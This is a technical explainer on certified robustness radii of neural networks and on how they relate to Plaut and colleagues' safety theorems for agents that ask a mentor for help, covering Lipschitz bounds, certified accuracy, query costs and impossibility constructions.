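# Certified robustness radii as a measure of how large neural networks' stable neighbourhoods are

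## Stable neighbourhoods and how their size is measured

A certified robustness radius is a proven distance around an input within which a neural network's prediction cannot change. Research on these radii grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, traces the discovery to two groups who worked independently in the early 2010s. Both found that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input could make a trained classifier give a different answer, sometimes when a person would see no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. They proposed many defences, but stronger attacks broke a good number of them, and part of the field turned to guarantees that hold against every attack.

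The radii also bear on whether a network's behaviour is stable over large enough distances for safety proofs that rely on similar situations being alike. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) give such proofs for a learning agent that can make irreparable errors, such as crashing a car. The agent can ask a supervisor, called the mentor, which action to take, and can copy that action in a similar situation later without asking again. The proofs assume that copying reduces safety only slightly when the two situations are close together, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Certified radii quantify a related property of real networks, the distance over which their behaviour stays the same.

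### Classifiers, distances and the stable radius

A classifier assigns each input one label from a finite list. A neural network does this by computing a numerical score for every label and picking the label that scores highest. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

A classifier's labels can be actions. In Plaut and colleagues' work, the mentor's policy maps each input to one of a finite set of actions, so it is a classifier. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that play Atari games or drive on a simulated highway. Their networks estimate the long-run reward of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the estimates serve as scores. For each situation, Wu and colleagues compute a lower bound on how much the agent's observation can change without altering its action. A policy that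 outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, is not a classifier unless its designer divides the range into finitely many steps.

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 for dark and 1 for full brightness. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any one position. If every number in an image changes by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 whatever the size of the image, while the ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the list's length.

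For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, the stable radius is the ℓ2 distance from *x* to the nearest input on which *f* predicts something else:

$$\text{stable radius of } f \text{ at } x \;=\; \inf\{\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \;:\; f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}$$

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) and a later overview, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), use the same idea with ℓ∞ distance in place of ℓ2 and call it "pointwise robustness". The stable radius is a worst-case quantity, so one direction in which a small move changes the prediction makes it small, even if the prediction stays the same under much longer moves in almost every other direction. Random noise of the same length as an adversarial change rarely changes the predicted label.

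For very simple classifiers, a formula gives the stable radius exactly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the formula for a linear classifier with two labels, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and chooses the label by the sign of the total. Its stable radius is the absolute value of that total divided by the length of the weight vector. No such formula is known for neural networks in general. For networks built from the common ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero), deciding whether some input within a given distance changes the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. As of 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

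One way around this uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance moved in its input. A classifier's label has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the boundary between two labels. The scores that determine the label can have one, and when that constant is known, the margin at an input can be converted into a distance the input can move without changing the label.

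### Bounds from proofs and from attacks

Since the exact stable radius is out of reach for most networks, researchers close in on it from both sides. A proof supplies a certified radius, written *r*, which cannot exceed the stable radius. An attack, meaning a search for a nearby input with a different label, supplies a distance that cannot fall below it:

$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; \text{stable radius} \;\le\; \text{distance to the nearest known adversarial example}$$

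Either bound can be far from the true stable radius. Most proof methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify a distance over which the network is stable, and the stable radius may be large even when the certified radius is zero. A failed attack does not prove that the network is stable, because a better attack may succeed.

Brau and colleagues give examples of an upper and a lower bound on the stable radius, using a single photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network classified the photograph with a margin of 10.2. Moving the image by about 0.07 in the worst direction they examined reduced the margin to zero, so the network's stable radius there is at most about 0.07. A second network, built so that its Lipschitz constant could not exceed 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph. Its stable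 radius is therefore at least about 0.24, which makes it the more stable network at that image. The ordinary network was less stable despite its large margin because its scores were much steeper, so a large margin means little without a known Lipschitz constant.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares both ends of the bracket, the certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds, on one model. The model takes rotated handwritten digits and outputs a number, and the radius is the distance over which that number stays within a tolerance. On 82 test inputs, the attack distance was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The comparison left out 18 further inputs on which the attack reached its search limit without success, so the average over all 100 could well be higher. This ratio cannot be used to tell how much of the gap comes from a weak proof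 and how much from a weak attack. In practice, a certified radius is safe to rely on but is a poor estimate of where the stable neighbourhood actually ends.

The same bracket holds for whole test sets. Certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. Both conditions are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would be perfectly stable and would get a perfect score if correctness were not required. Some certified classifiers can also abstain, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that an abstention counts as a failure, just as a wrong label does. At *r* = 0 stability is not required, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, or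 a little less if the method abstains. As *r* grows, certified accuracy can fall but not rise.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the bracket for accuracies as follows. True robust accuracy at *r* is the share of inputs that are correct and whose stable radius really is at least *r*. Certified accuracy lies at or below it, and empirical accuracy, the share that stays correct under the best available attack, lies at or above it:

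$$\text{certified accuracy at } r \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy at } r \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack at } r$$

All three terms must refer to the same *r*, but some published tables mix radii. For a network with Lipschitz constant 4 on CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues report 62.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 and 51.8% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, following the separate customs of the two research communities. The lower bound appears to exceed the upper bound only because the radii differ. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 62.1% and the network's ordinary accuracy of 78.2% at 0.141, and is at most 51.8% at 0.5.

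Another line of that table gives a baseline, an ordinarily trained network that classified 93.0% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attack algorithms, when images could be changed by a distance of up to 0.5. So for nearly every image that the network classified correctly, there was an input within 0.5 that it labelled differently. This result is firm because the attack produced those inputs.

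Certified accuracy is measured on a test set and describes new inputs only to the extent that they resemble that set. A certified radius is computed for a single input and does not require the correct label, so an agent could in principle compute one for a situation it has never encountered.

### How large the distances are

The figures given so far mean little without a scale to compare them with. A 32×32 colour image, the CIFAR-10 format, consists of 3,072 numbers. An all-black and an all-white image of that size are √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart, which is the maximum distance between two inputs, or the diameter of the input space. Images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are usually 224×224, which gives 150,528 numbers and a diameter of about 388.

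The radii 36/255 (0.141) and 1.0 are both common, the first mostly for small images and the second more often for ImageNet. The table compares them with the size of the space. Screens usually display 256 levels of brightness per colour, numbered 0 to 255. The last two rows give the change in levels when the whole radius is spread evenly over every number in the image.

| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
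|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Diameter of the input space (ℓ2) | 55.4 | 388 |
| 0.141 as a share of the diameter | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 1.0 as a share of the diameter | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| 0.141 spread evenly, in brightness levels | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 spread evenly, in brightness levels | 4.6 | 0.66 |

So each customary radius is about a quarter of one percent of the diameter for the images it is usually used with, or less than one brightness level per number if spread evenly. A change concentrated in a few numbers can be larger in each of them, but turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each and moves the image by √3 ≈ 1.73, which is further than either radius. Cohen and colleagues give similar figures for a radius of 1.0, which allows a change of 255 levels in one colour value, 80 levels in ten of them, 25 in a hundred or 8 in a thousand.

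The customary ℓ2 radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), where it is the radius of an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The paper multiplies the ℓ∞ radius by √(*n*/π), where *n* is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 when *n* is 1,024, the number of pixels, but would give about 63/255 if *n* were 3,072, the number of colour values. The radius is therefore a convention for comparing methods, and nobody derived it from what people can see or what a safe agent would need.

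*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the overlap between an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball of the same volume shrinks towards zero as a share of that volume as the number of dimensions *n* grows, so balls of equal volume are not interchangeable either. An ℓ2 certificate of radius *r* is only guaranteed to cover all ℓ∞ changes up to *r*/√*n*. To cover a change of 2/255 in every number of a CIFAR-10 image, a network needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, about three times the customary one. The same problem arises with inputs much smaller than images. In the intrusion-detection work, an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 can mean an ℓ2 distance of 0.19 to 0.26, more than the certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15. Plaut and colleagues state local generalization in straight-line distance, so ℓ2 radii are the natural ones to compare with their theorems.

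### What "provably constant" covers

The strength of the proof depends on the method. A bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certificate that holds with certainty. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier by its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. It estimates that vote from samples, so its certificates hold only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues limited the chance of an invalid radius to at most 0.1% per input. Their certificates cover only the majority vote, not the original network.

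Both kinds of proof assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and Brau and colleagues describe the problems this can cause. Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certification program, found exploitable flaws in the published code of an earlier method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common shortcut for computing a layer's Lipschitz constant is also risky because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

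Even a flawless certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius. If the network gives a wrong answer at the centre of the neighbourhood, it gives that same answer everywhere within the radius. Certified accuracy excludes errors at the centre, because test images come with correct labels, but the points around each image have no labels, so the measure assumes that the centre's label is right for all of them. This assumption is reasonable for a photograph when each pixel value changes by less than one brightness level. It needs separate justification for an agent, because a small change in the situation can make a safe action dangerous, and a policy that keeps choosing that action is unsafe even though it is stable.

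## What the theorems on avoiding catastrophe assume about smoothness

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues apply to an agent that learns while deployed, without practice runs or resets after errors. They bound how much more dangerous the agent can be than its mentor, and the bound is proportional to the constant L in local generalization. Whether certified radii are useful in applying these guarantees therefore depends on what L measures.

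### The model

An agent acts for T steps. At each step it observes a state, which is a list of *n* numbers describing its situation, and picks one of finitely many actions. Every action in every state has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so small risks accumulate quickly. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%.

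The agent never sees a payoff. Plaut and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since people observe whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, which follow a fixed policy. The mentor may be imperfect, but because the theorems compare the agent with the mentor, they guarantee little if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

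Let μ<sub>t</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and let π<sup>m</sup>(*s*) be the mentor's action in state *s*. The added harm over a run is the expected total by which the agent's payoffs fall short of the mentor's:

$$\text{added harm} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - \mu_t(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Both payoffs refer to the states that the agent itself reaches. If the agent is not safer than the mentor at any step, the added harm also limits the loss in the overall chance of survival, because two products of numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most the sum of the differences between their factors. An added harm of 0.01 then means that the agent's chance of surviving the run is at most one percentage point below the mentor's.

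Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average harm per step approach 0 as T grows, which is too weak for avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1/√T risk of catastrophe at every step. The average goes to 0, but for T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added harm over a run to go to 0 as T grows. The total is smaller for longer runs because an agent that expects a longer run applies a stricter rule for asking for help from the start. They also require the number of queries to the mentor to be sublinear in T, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to 0.

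### Local generalization

The smoothness assumption is that some constant L > 0 satisfies the following inequality for all states *s* and *s′* and every step *t*:

$$\left|\,\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

- μ<sub>t</sub>(*s*, π<sup>m</sup>(*s*)) is the payoff in the current state *s* when the agent takes the action that the mentor would choose there.
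- μ<sub>t</sub>(*s*, π<sup>m</sup>(*s′*)) is the payoff in the same state *s* when the agent instead copies the mentor's action from another state *s′*.
- ‖*s* − *s′*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two states.
- L converts distance into lost safety. If L = 1, copying an action from a state 0.05 away costs at most five percentage points of safety in that step.

The inequality compares the payoffs of two actions in the same state, not the danger of two different states. When the mentor would act identically in *s* and *s′*, the left side is zero and the condition holds automatically. When the mentor's actions differ, the condition requires them to be almost equally safe if *s* and *s′* are close. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so the condition also holds automatically for states more than 1/L apart. If copying the mentor's action from a state at distance D would turn a safe step into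 a certain catastrophe, L must be at least 1/D.

The local generalization inequality constrains the mentor's policy and the payoffs jointly, and does not involve the agent's own network. Smooth payoffs are neither necessary nor sufficient for it to hold. A mentor who always takes the same action satisfies it however abruptly the payoffs vary, because there is never a different action to copy. Now suppose one action is perfectly safe in every state and another is fatal in every state. These payoffs are as smooth as possible, because neither action's payoff changes with the state. But a mentor who switches from the safe action to the fatal one at some boundary violates the inequality for every finite L, because copying across the boundary changes the payoff by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

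An optimal mentor rules out the second case. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the payoff of each fixed action has Lipschitz constant L and the mentor always chooses the safest action, local generalization holds with constant 2L. Suppose the mentor chooses action *a* in *s′* and action *b* in *s*. The payoff of *a* is lower in *s* than in *s′* by at most L times the distance between the two states. In *s′*, *a* is at least as safe as *b*, because the mentor is optimal there. The payoff of *b* also differs between the two states by at most L times the distance, so in *s* the payoff of *a* is below that of *b* by at most 2L times the distance.

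A stable radius of the mentor's policy would be directly relevant to the condition, because copying the mentor's action from one input to another loses nothing within the region where that action stays the same. The radius of the agent's own network is not directly relevant, since a stable policy can still be unsafe.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with medical images. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are alike in density, location and so on. If the risk jumped for every spot larger than 3 mm, local generalization might fail for an encoding that records size as a single number. They answer that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, because the two situations would not really be similar. The state can be any numerical description of the agent's situation, and the assumption requires only that some such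 description satisfy the inequality. The agent has to compute the distance from the current state to the nearest of certain earlier states, but it does not have to construct the description or know L.

This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but shifts much of the difficulty to measuring distance. Distances must be measured in the encoding where the inequality holds. If an agent measures distance between raw pixels, the payoffs and the mentor have to be compatible with pixel distance. An encoding that separates a 3 mm spot from a 3.1 mm spot exactly when the risk jumps between them already contains information about the risk. Plaut and colleagues call measuring these distances far from trivial, though they think it is easier than building the whole encoding. They compare having exact distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

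### When the agent asks for help

The agent in *Safe Learning* combines an ordinary learning algorithm, called the default, with a test for unfamiliar states. The default learns to predict the mentor's actions and would be adequate if no error were catastrophic. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It observes the current state and obtains the default's proposed action.
2. It looks through the states in which it previously asked for help because they were unfamiliar, keeps those in which the mentor's answer was the proposed action, and finds the nearest one.
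3. If that state is within the familiarity threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If it is further away, or no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the answer.

The restriction to matching answers is essential. It means the same case can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose ε is 0.2 mm and the agent has asked about two spots that differ only in size. The mentor recommended no biopsy at 3 mm and a biopsy at 4 mm. Now the agent sees a spot of 3.1 mm. If the default proposes no biopsy, the agent follows it, since the matching case is 0.1 mm away. If the default proposes a biopsy, the nearest matching case is 0.9 mm away, so the agent asks the mentor.

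The default also trains on the mentor's answers at randomly chosen steps. These random queries are separate from the stored cases in step 4. When one falls on a familiar state, the agent still takes the default's proposed action and uses the mentor's answer only to improve later proposals.

### The bound on added harm

The bound follows from checking each step of the run. The agent adds no harm when it asks about an unfamiliar state, because it then takes the mentor's action. It also adds no harm when it does not need to ask and the default's proposal agrees with the mentor. Harm is possible only when the agent follows a default proposal that disagrees with the mentor.

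In that case the agent has a stored state *s′* within ε of the current state *s*, and the mentor's action in *s′* was the one the agent is now taking. Local generalization then gives

$$\mu_t(s,a) \;=\; \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s')) \;\ge\; \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \;\ge\; \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - L\varepsilon$$

so the step costs at most Lε. Let M be a bound on the expected number of steps on which the default disagrees with the mentor. Adding up the steps gives

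$$\text{added harm} \;\le\; L\,\varepsilon\,M$$

The default controls how often the agent can be wrong, and the familiarity test controls how much each error can cost. Neither has to eliminate errors. An agent that keeps the added harm below a target δ needs

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{L\,M}$$

For δ = 0.01 and M = 10, the threshold is 0.001 when L = 1 and 0.00001 when L = 100. The threshold is inversely proportional to L because a steeper loss of safety leaves less room for copying.

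Plaut and colleagues also bound the expected difference between the logarithms of the two survival probabilities by LεM divided by the smallest possible payoff. Unlike the additive bound, this one requires every payoff to stay above some positive number, so it excludes actions that are certainly fatal.

The agent can run without knowing L, because its instructions use only ε. A designer who wants to guarantee a particular δ needs an upper bound on L, since the same ε gives very different guarantees for L = 1 and L = 100. Plaut and colleagues avoid needing this bound by choosing ε from T and n alone. The harm then eventually falls for any L, but the run length needed to reach a particular level of harm remains unknown. The agent's behaviour does not depend on the payoffs either, so one run satisfies the bound for every set of payoffs compatible with local generalization.

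### What the bound costs in queries

A small ε makes the agent safer but also makes more states unfamiliar. Let *k* be the expected number of random training queries and D the largest distance between two states in the run. The expected total number of queries is at most of order

$$k \;+\; M \;+\; (\text{number of actions}) \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[D^n]}{\varepsilon^n}$$

The last term comes from a packing argument. If the unfamiliar states in which the default agreed with the mentor are grouped by action, any two states in the same group must be more than ε apart. Otherwise, when the agent reached the later one, it would have found the earlier one within ε with a matching answer and would not have asked. The maximum number of points that can be this far apart in a region of diameter D grows like (D/ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected number of unfamiliar states in which the default disagreed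 with the mentor is at most M.

With ε = 0.001 and D = 1, the ratio (D/ε)<sup>*n*</sup> is a thousand in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. The expression leaves out a constant that also grows with the dimension, up to about 2.1<sup>*n*</sup> in the proof. These are worst-case upper bounds, and states that cluster in a few places would require fewer queries. An agent cannot ask more than T times, so once the bound exceeds T, it no longer shows that the agent becomes independent of its mentor.

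Rescaling the encoding does not help. Dividing every coordinate by 100 makes L 100 times larger and the diameter of the space, D, 100 times smaller. Inserting the required threshold into the packing term gives (L·M·D/δ)<sup>*n*</sup>, which depends on L and D only through their product. A value of L therefore means little without the value of D.

### The final rates

M depends on how hard the mentor's policy is to learn. The theorems assume that the policy belongs to a known class whose VC dimension or Littlestone dimension is a finite number *d*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure for states that an adversary may choose one by one. If the Littlestone dimension is *d*, some default that receives the mentor's answer on every step differs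 from the mentor at most *d* times in expectation, however long the run.

Seeing every answer would defeat the purpose. With only *k* random training queries, M is of order (T/*k*)·(*d* log *k* + *c*). The constant *c* describes how concentrated the distribution of states can be relative to a fixed reference distribution, and it is 0 in the Littlestone case. Under the VC assumption *c* must be finite, so an adversary cannot place the states exactly where it likes. Plaut and colleagues set

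$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}$$

M then grows like T<sup>1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, apart from the logarithm, while ε shrinks at twice that exponent. Their product goes to 0:

$$\text{added harm} \;=\; O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T + c)\right)$$

$$\text{queries} \;=\; O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d + c + \mathbb{E}[D^n])\right)$$

The harm bound and the share of steps with a query depend on the same power of T. The table gives the value of this power of T for a run of one million steps, leaving out all other factors, and shows how much T has to grow to halve it.

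| Dimensions *n* | Threshold ε | T<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup> | Growth in T that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | about 4 million times |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> times |

The threshold is larger in high dimensions because a small one would require too many queries. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large *n* their bounds are only barely sublinear. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could help, since it would not have to cover the whole space with queries.

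In these results, the total harm is finite over a horizon T that the agent knows in advance. For a given T, ε and M, LεM is a specific number rather than a limit. It applies to that run and does not guarantee that the same ε would remain sufficient indefinitely, since M can grow. Restarting with ever longer horizons is a standard technique that removes the need to know T.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* gives concrete bounds for one-dimensional states. It assumes that the line divides into at most K intervals, on each of which the mentor's action is constant. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm splits the line into small buckets and asks the mentor at least once in every bucket it uses. If the starting buckets have length 1/*g*, the added harm is at most 2LKT/*g*², and the number of queries is at most (D + 4)·*g*. For L = 1, K = 2, D = 1 and a million steps, setting *g* to about 31,600 limits the added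 harm to 0.004 and the queries to about 158,000, or 16% of the steps. These bounds hold even if an adversary picks every state.

*Safe Learning* extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In that setting, an action influences which state comes next, some states are impossible to leave, and the agent and the mentor may end up in very different states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on added harm. The shortfall is sublinear, so the average loss per step goes to 0.

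This requires a stronger form of local generalization, in which copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probability of landing in any given set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two states. The condition is hard to meet when an action's outcome is nearly certain. If two actions lead with certainty to different next states, the probability of landing in a set that contains only one of them changes from 0 to 1, even if the next states are almost identical. Random variation in the outcomes can make L finite, but a deterministic machine may fail the condition wherever its mentor switches actions.

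### What fails without the assumptions

Local generalization alone does not make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has a worst case in which its chance of survival falls towards 0 while the mentor's remains 1. This holds even when the states are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the whole sequence in advance.

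The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is correct. The correct action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls with slope L towards the middle. Since the two actions are equally safe at every edge, the correct action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is correct in any other.

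The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps, T. With a million steps, 100 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent never asks in at least 99% of the sections and can do no better there than guess. A wrong guess carries at most a 0.00005 chance of catastrophe, and 0.000025 on average. But the agent guesses wrong on roughly 495,000 steps, so its chance of surviving the run is about 4 in a million. With a million sections, the same argument would fail because the risk from each wrong guess would be too small. Even a wrong guess on every step would leave a survival chance of around 61% or more.

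Smoothness limits how much harm an error can do, but not how many errors occur. The section policies, taken over all T, have no finite VC dimension, so no finite *d* bounds M.

Plaut and colleagues also show that without local generalization, an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor's policy is simple. They use policies that take one action inside a single interval and the other action everywhere else, a class with VC dimension 2. The mentor's interval is one of many sections, and the agent doesn't know which. Any action that differs from the mentor's is catastrophic, so the agent can fail even if it makes few errors. An agent with few queries will probably never query the mentor in that section, but some state will probably fall there.

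### Smoothness without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive for every deployed system. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step the agent either abstains, which yields a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the reward from committing has Lipschitz constant L and is positive at one reference input, which represents familiar conditions.

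These assumptions make cautious experiments possible. At a distance D from the reference input, the reward from committing must be greater than −L·D, so a trial close to familiar conditions can lead to only a limited loss. The agent's own policy matters more here than in the mentor model because the reward comes from executing it. If a tiny change in the input makes the policy switch to a much worse action, the reward jumps and no finite L exists.

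Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary but has limits. If the inputs' average distance from the reference input is infinite, an algorithm that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee a sublinear loss compared with the best choices. The agent cannot tell whether committing at that distance is harmless or disastrous without trying it, and one trial may cause a loss of about L·T.

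Their algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the reference input. It divides the region into small cells and commits unless the evidence from a cell shows that committing is harmful. In the version on Liaw and Plaut's conference poster, the test for harm includes L multiplied by the size of a cell, so this agent does need a value for L. For a fixed distribution of inputs, the total loss is sublinear but need not go to 0, a weaker guarantee than the one with a mentor. The bound again gets worse quickly as *n* grows.

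Safe Bayesian optimization addresses the related problem of finding the best setting of a system from noisy trials when every trial must be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt and applied it to movie recommendation and to therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. Its smoothness assumption takes the form of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that specifies how strongly the values at nearby points are related.

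A known Lipschitz constant also gives a rule for enlarging a set of safe settings. If a safety score with Lipschitz constant L exceeds the required minimum by *h* at one setting, every setting within *h*/L is also safe. The same division converts a network's margin into a certified radius, and it requires L or an upper bound on it. If the assumed L is too small, the rule may admit unsafe settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* raises a similar concern about most existing methods based on Gaussian processes, whose use of regularity introduces "an additional critical hyperparameter". The mentor-based agent does not need such a value because it queries the mentor and never has to certify a region by itself. Its designer still needs a bound on L to guarantee a particular level of safety.

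## Certificates from Lipschitz-bounded networks

One way to get a certified radius is to divide a network's margin by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink as the input moves. For ordinary networks, the known upper bounds on this rate are usually too high to be useful, so Lipschitz-bounded networks use layers that keep the rate low by design.

### From margin to radius

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the network's whole list of scores, in ℓ2 distance. The lead of the predicted label over a rival shrinks fastest when the leader's score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. If each changes by 1, the list moves by √2 and the lead shrinks by 2. The lead therefore loses at most √2 per unit that the scores move, and at most √2·K per unit that the input moves. The margin is the lead over the closest rival, so the label cannot change within

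$$r \;=\; \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

Suppose a network with K = 1 gives a picture the scores 2.1 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0.3 for frog. The margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. In the worst case, moving the picture by that distance ties the cat and dog scores at 1.85. The prediction is certified at the customary radii of 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282), but not at 108/255 (0.424).

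A network with K = 1 needs a margin of 0.20 to certify a radius of 36/255, and a margin of 1.41 to certify a radius of 1.0. The constrained network that certified a CIFAR-10 photograph at a radius of about 0.24 therefore had a margin of about 0.34, one-thirtieth of the ordinary network's 10.2.

Some certifiers replace √2·K with a separate bound for each rival class, which can give a larger radius. Murray (2026) describes this version in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and says one check takes milliseconds. The designer computes the constants once, after training. Certifying an input then takes one forward pass, which also produces the scores.

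### Why K is uninformative without the margin

Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten gives 21, 16 and 3. The margin becomes 5 and K becomes 10, so the radius is still 0.354. The predictions also stay the same for every input. If a network's K is known, dividing the scores by it gives a network with K = 1 that is exactly as stable.

Chiron and colleagues connect this rescaling to temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a network's confidence. Temperature scaling divides all scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the network's confidence, but it also divides the margin and K by the same number, so every certified radius stays the same.

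A similar ratio appears in learning theory, where *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) bounds a network's error on new data by a quantity that grows with the Lipschitz constant divided by the margin. K also cannot replace L in the catastrophe bounds, because L refers to probabilities, while a network's scores have no fixed scale.

K matters during training because the loss depends on the absolute size of the margin. Chiron and colleagues train with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. If only two labels compete, a margin of 5 already gives the leading label a probability of 99.3%, so increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss. That margin certifies a radius of 0.88 if K = 4, but only 0.028 if K = 128. Lowering K during training has the same effect as raising the temperature in the loss,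 so designers who fix K at 1 adjust the temperature instead.

### Why the product of layer constants is loose

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This product is quick to compute, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can.

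If one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each can stretch a vector by a factor of two, so the product bound is 4. Together, though, they return every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason why the product of layer norms is a loose bound. The bound holds for any activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it does not use the fact that a ReLU unit's slope always lies between 0 and 1. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that during ordinary training, the norms at all layers of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, often rise well above 1, and their product grows exponentially with depth.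 It also argues that a much smaller bound cannot hold for every network with the same layer norms. A better bound therefore has to use more information about the particular network.

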